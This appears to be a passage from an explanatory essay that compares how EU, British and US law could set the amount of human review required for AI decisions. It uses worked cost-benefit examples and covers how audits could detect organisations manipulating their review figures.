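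A precaution can also become permanent by default. If a disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, there is a 99% chance that none will happen in ten years, so ten years without one is weak evidence that the risk is lower. Ruling out a risk of that size with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 years without a disaster. The regulator should therefore say in advance what other evidence would justify lifting the precaution, such as tests of whether the system helps novices, or records of near misses.

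### Mandatory good practice

The remaining option is to require particular precautions regardless of the estimated risk. Britain did this for genetically modified micro-organisms. Its 2000 regulations required laboratories to follow accepted principles of good microbiological practice and keep up with new scientific knowledge, whether or not they had calculated the probability of an epidemic.

A similar rule for AI could require a person to approve every action by an AI agent that might cause serious and irreversible harm, such as ordering dangerous biological material or changing the controls of a power grid. Other tests would determine how much human review the remaining actions get. An inspector could check compliance with the rule without knowing the probability of a disaster.

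With this approach, the rule may require the wrong thing. If reviewers face thousands of harmless requests for every dangerous one, they may approve them all without much thought, and the company will have wasted its money. Feakins and colleagues warn that safety cases can similarly turn into paperwork for approving whatever the company has already decided to do. A detailed rule may also keep companies using an outdated precaution after a better one appears. Requiring companies to plant test cases among the requests, and to publish how many their reviewers catch, would at least expose reviews that don't work.

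Good practice is still the best starting point for human review of rare and disastrous AI actions, because it is the only one of the three that can work without an estimate of the probability or proof that the system is safe. Cost calculations can then help choose between precautions against the same disaster. If reviewers would prevent half the attacks for £5 million a year, and identity checks on users would prevent the same half for £1 million, the company should start with the identity checks, whether it expects one attack in 100 years or one in a million years.

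## Do AI laws already contain a test of this kind?

An authority has to set good practice for human review, and AI laws are the obvious place to look for it. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has the most detailed requirements. It bans some uses of AI and allows "high-risk" systems only under strict conditions. High-risk systems include many that screen job applicants, assess welfare claims or control the safety of a product. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system, and some on the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

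### Articles 9 and 14

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, which incorporates the July 2026 changes, the risk remaining from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must be "judged to be acceptable". The provider must eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development. For risks it can't eliminate, it must add adequate control measures where appropriate.

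The article doesn't mention cost, so its test of technical feasibility, read literally, is stricter than ALARP. Suppose a provider could prevent one more death by spending £30 million on rebuilding its system. If preventing a death is valued at £2 million, the cost is 15 times the benefit, and ALARP would not require the work even with a disproportion factor of 10. The literal test would require it, because the work is technically feasible.

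Other phrases in Article 9 do leave room for cost, without fixing how much weight it gets. The article covers only risks that the provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate, and it calls for "an appropriate balance" in implementing the measures.

The feasibility standard also applies only to design and development. A hospital's reviewers would count as a control measure, which has to be "adequate". So even on the strictest reading, Article 9 doesn't require anyone to review every case. The provider must test the system against thresholds set in advance, but Article 9 doesn't specify their level. One provider could accept one wrong decision in 500, while another could accept one in 5,000.

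Article 14 requires human oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider has to design the system so that people can understand its limits, avoid trusting it too much, override its decisions and stop it. This mostly obliges the provider to make oversight possible. The Act separately requires deployers to assign oversight to competent people with the authority to do it, but for most systems it doesn't specify what share of decisions they must check. In the hospital example, one lawyer could call reviewing the riskiest 10% of patients commensurate with the risk, and another could say the same of reviewing everyone.

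Neither article applies yet. The original date for most high-risk systems was 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it. Under *Article 113*, the date is now 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education. For AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, it is 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). According to the regulation's preamble, companies had difficulty preparing partly because technical standards were late. The regulation also moved machinery out of the full high-risk regime. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must write the high-risk requirements into machinery law instead.

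### "As far as possible" or "reasonably"?

The negotiators of the EU's AI Act could have settled the role of cost in reducing risk, but the final text took elements from two earlier versions. The Commission's 2021 draft required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", while the European Parliament's amendments of June 2023 introduced a standard of reasonableness. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) compared the two in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, before the final negotiations, and preferred Parliament's.

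| Question | Commission's draft | Parliament's amendments | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the remaining risk be? | "Judged acceptable" | "Reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "Judged to be acceptable" |
| How far must design reduce risks? | "As far as possible" | "As far as technically feasible" | "In as far as technically feasible" |
| Does the provider weigh measures against the system's benefits? | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned |

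Fraser and Bello y Villarino based much of their case on medical devices, for which EU law already required manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible. In 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that treated this phrase as equivalent to ALARP. A later clarification ruled out all economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices then complained that manufacturers no longer knew when to stop reducing risks, and one trade publication advised companies to keep their economic analysis in a separate document.

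This is a good argument against the stricter wording, because an inspector can't challenge a calculation that the company has hidden. It is weaker as evidence about safety, because a few pieces of advice to manufacturers don't show how many hid their calculations or whether patients were worse off.

In practice, companies took "as far as possible" to mean "as far as the state of the art", which for medical devices was close to ordinary good industry practice. Fraser and Bello y Villarino thought AI companies would similarly copy the largest technology firms. They noted that in January 2023 Google had announced it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted to keep up with OpenAI. A standard that follows the leading firms can therefore fall for commercial reasons, as it would if competing hospitals all dropped their reviewers.

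Reasonableness also has a serious weakness, which they acknowledged. It lets a company that profits from cutting costs judge how much other people's rights are worth. To counter this, they proposed giving precaution more weight than cost and involving regulators and the people affected. They suggested ALARP as a "third way", since it already favours precaution.

The final text doesn't adopt ALARP, and the standard it does adopt is open to argument. Parliament proposed the word "reasonably" for the acceptability test and the negotiators left it out, which suggests that they didn't want a cost test there. But they also dropped "as far as possible". The better reading is probably that cost may count, because a provider could go on making feasible improvements for ever. Even on that reading, it is unclear whether the provider may stop when the cost of an improvement equals its benefit or only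 when the cost is ten times the benefit.

Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, argues that the Act's rules for high-risk systems already amount to ALARP. He sets out three tests:

- The provider must anticipate misuse that a reasonable provider would foresee, such as a busy doctor relying too heavily on the system's advice.
- Its measures must be "appropriate", meaning that they work and that their burden is not grossly disproportionate to the risk they remove.
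- It must keep up with the state of the art, so a risk that is acceptable today may stop being acceptable when a better safeguard appears.

None of these provides a number. Teichmann himself notes that the Act has no numerical thresholds for harms such as bias or loss of privacy. His examples suggest closer oversight for a system that sorts emergency patients than for one that screens CVs, but they don't show how many of either system's decisions people should check.

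The legal basis for his reading is also weak. Article 9 doesn't contain "grossly disproportionate", and the work he cites for the phrase is about the risk of financial investments. He treats "as far as possible" as another way of saying ALARP, which the Commission rejected for medical devices. *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept under the EU AI Act* also includes the cost of measures, alongside fundamental rights and the purposes of the companies involved, but does so as part of a proposed framework. A company that used gross disproportion to justify its level of review would be relying on academic interpretation until a court or an official standard confirmed it.

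### British safety and data protection law

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, but it can apply ALARP to physical dangers from AI under existing law. HSE's published position is that the 1974 Act covers AI that affects health and safety at work. HSE expects a risk assessment and controls that reduce risks, including those from cyberattacks, so far as is reasonably practicable.

Suppose a warehouse uses AI to steer vehicles around its staff. A supervisor who watched the vehicles and could stop them would cost £40,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of a death by 1 in 100. At HSE's value of £2.264 million, that benefit is worth £22,640, so the ratio of cost to benefit is about 1.8. With a disproportion factor of 2 or 3, the company would have to employ the supervisor. The whole test legally applies here, although HSE's approach to AI includes no review rate or special disproportion factor.

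The hospital example is less likely to reach an HSE inspector, because HSE generally leaves the quality of clinical care to the health regulators.

Data protection law covers many decisions that safety law does not, such as refusing a loan. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the rules on automated decisions, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. They apply to "significant" decisions, meaning those with a legal or similarly important effect on a person, when no human is meaningfully involved. The organisation must tell the person about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask.

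The rules are stricter for sensitive information such as health records. An organisation generally can't use such information to make a significant decision without meaningful human involvement unless the person has explicitly consented, or the decision meets narrow conditions about contracts, legal authority and the public interest. A hospital that let AI clear 90,000 patients with no human involvement could break data protection law even if the reviews cost so much relative to their benefit that ALARP wouldn't require them, because these rules make no exception for cost.

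For other decisions, the review rate depends on how many people request one. Suppose a lender's AI system refuses 50,000 applicants, 2,000 of them wrongly. If 500 ask for a review, including 60 of those wrongly refused, and reviewers catch 60% of the errors, the lender corrects 36 mistakes. Reviewing a random 5,000 would correct about 120. Reviewing on request takes fewer reviews per correction, about 14 instead of 42, but it leaves 1,940 of the wrongly refused applicants without a review.

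The law doesn't define "meaningful" by a detection rate, though ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. A reviewer who approves nearly everything in a few seconds would be hard to describe as meaningfully involved. An organisation that measured its detection rate would have much better evidence of whether its reviewers were meaningfully involved than one that only counted reviews.

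### A barge without an attendant

In the United States, the nearest thing to a general test is the law of negligence. Fraser and Bello y Villarino list four considerations that courts use: how likely the harm is, how serious it would be, what a precaution costs and how much it would reduce the activity's usefulness. One of the cases they cite, *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), is about human oversight.

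A barge broke loose in New York harbour in 1944 and sank. Its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the loss it would cause. He decided that the owner should have had an attendant aboard during working hours in daylight, when the harbour was busy, and left open whether one was needed at night.

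Hand's formula is the review rule with a disproportion factor of 1, if the attendant would have prevented the accident. His decision also resembles the marginal test, because he considered the dangerous hours separately. His approach would require the hospital to review the riskiest 10,000 patients but not the other 90,000. But courts seldom do the arithmetic, because they rarely have reliable figures for the probability or the loss.

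The legal scholar Andrew Selbst argued in 2020 that AI makes negligence law harder to apply. A doctor may be unable to predict which of a system's outputs will be wrong, and people have limited ability to monitor a machine that is usually right. If nobody could reasonably have spotted an error, a court would do better to ask whether the organisation acted reasonably in relying on that kind of review than to blame the reviewer.

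A negligence claim can also fail when the missing review would have been worth its cost. A patient usually has to prove that the missing precaution would probably have prevented the harm. The patient can argue this if competent reviewers catch 60% of such errors, but the claim may fail if they catch only 40%, even though a review of one of the riskiest patients would still be worth £160 and cost £80. Some states reduce this problem by allowing damages for a lost chance.

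### Who would set the floor, and what could go wrong?

A regulator that wanted a calculated review floor would have to divide the work. The government or the regulator should publish the money value of each kind of harm and the disproportion factor, because these are political choices. The organisation using the AI system can measure the system's error rate, the reviewers' detection rate and the cost of a review. Technical standards bodies could describe how to measure these, but Fraser and Bello y Villarino doubt that such bodies have the experience or legitimacy to decide how much risk to people's rights is acceptable.

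In Britain, HSE could put the method in an Approved Code of Practice for dangers at work. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, would be better suited to cover lending or recruitment. Either regulator would need good records, because an organisation that wanted fewer reviewers could manipulate every input to the method.

| What the organisation records | How it could lower the floor | How an auditor could check |
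|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Count only the mistakes that people complain about | Fully recheck a random sample from the complete list of decisions |
| Detection rate | Rush the reviewers, then report how little they catch | Hide known errors among ordinary cases and allow a reasonable time for each |
| Cost per review | Include managers and offices it would pay for anyway | Compare the payroll with and without the reviewers |
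| Value of the harm | Leave out distress, or count only compensation it has paid | Use the regulator's published values |
| Correct decisions overturned | Record disputed corrections as reviewers' mistakes | Have an independent expert decide a sample |
| Risk groups | Mix dangerous cases with safe ones | Repeat the calculation using the system's original risk scores |

Small distortions compound because the formula multiplies its inputs. For the riskiest patients in the hospital example, a review is worth £240 and costs £80. Suppose the hospital misreported each figure by no more than 30%, giving an error rate of 0.7% instead of 1%, a detection rate of 45% instead of 60%, harm of £30,000 instead of £40,000, and a cost of £100 instead of £80. The benefit would appear to be about £95, so the review would fail at a factor of 1 but still pass at a factor of 2.

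An organisation has a reason to report a low detection rate when it wants a lower floor, and a high one when it wants to prove its reviewers are meaningfully involved, so regulators should require the same figure for both purposes.

An audit can catch large distortions at a reasonable cost when errors are fairly common. Suppose the hospital claimed an error rate of 0.5% among its riskiest patients. If that was true, a thorough recheck of 1,000 decisions should find about five mistakes, with only a 3% chance of finding ten or more. If the true rate was 1%, the auditor would find ten or more about half the time, so several years of audits would probably expose the hospital. Among the safer patients, where one decision in 900 is wrong, 1,000 rechecks would find about one mistake and prove very little.

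Records also have to be kept until the outcome is known. The AI Act requires deployers to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, but a missed cancer may not be discovered for two years. A regulator would need the original decision, the reviewer's decision and the outcome in the same record. The regulator should also choose the auditor and charge the organisation for the work, because an auditor who depends on the organisation for next year's contract has a reason to accept its figures.

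### A fixed quota instead

An inspector can check a quota, such as reviewing 10% of all decisions, by counting, and nobody has to put a price on a death. Article 14 of the EU AI Act contains a rule of this kind for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately confirm it.

Having two people check each match probably works well. If each person independently notices 60% of false matches, one checker would let through 40 out of 100 and two would let through only 16. The benefit would be smaller if the same blurred photograph fooled both. The rule doesn't cover people whom the system fails to recognise. Although it is the Act's clearest quota, EU or national law can waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum if two checks would be disproportionate. These include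 some of the areas where a false match could do the most harm.

A quota for ordinary decisions has bigger problems. The organisation can meet it by reviewing only the easiest cases or by giving reviewers ten seconds for each case. The quota also stays the same when the risk changes. If the error rate among the hospital's safer patients rose fourfold, a review of one of them would be worth about £107 and cost £80. A calculated floor would require full review even at a factor of 1, but a 10% quota would require nothing more. If the error rate among the riskiest patients fell to a tenth of its present level, the hospital would still have to pay £80 for each review worth £24.

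The two can work together. A regulator could require every organisation to review a small random sample, mainly to measure errors, and use a calculated floor to decide which other cases need review. For the hospital, reviewing a random 5% of cases would cost £400,000 a year. The sample would contain about ten wrong decisions, enough for a rough check on the error rate.

A clinic with 500 patients a year would expect only one error a year, so its own records could never support a calculation. It would need an error rate pooled from many clinics that use the same system. The provider is the obvious organisation to compile that rate, but it has the strongest reason to make it look low, so the regulator would have to audit the provider's figures too.
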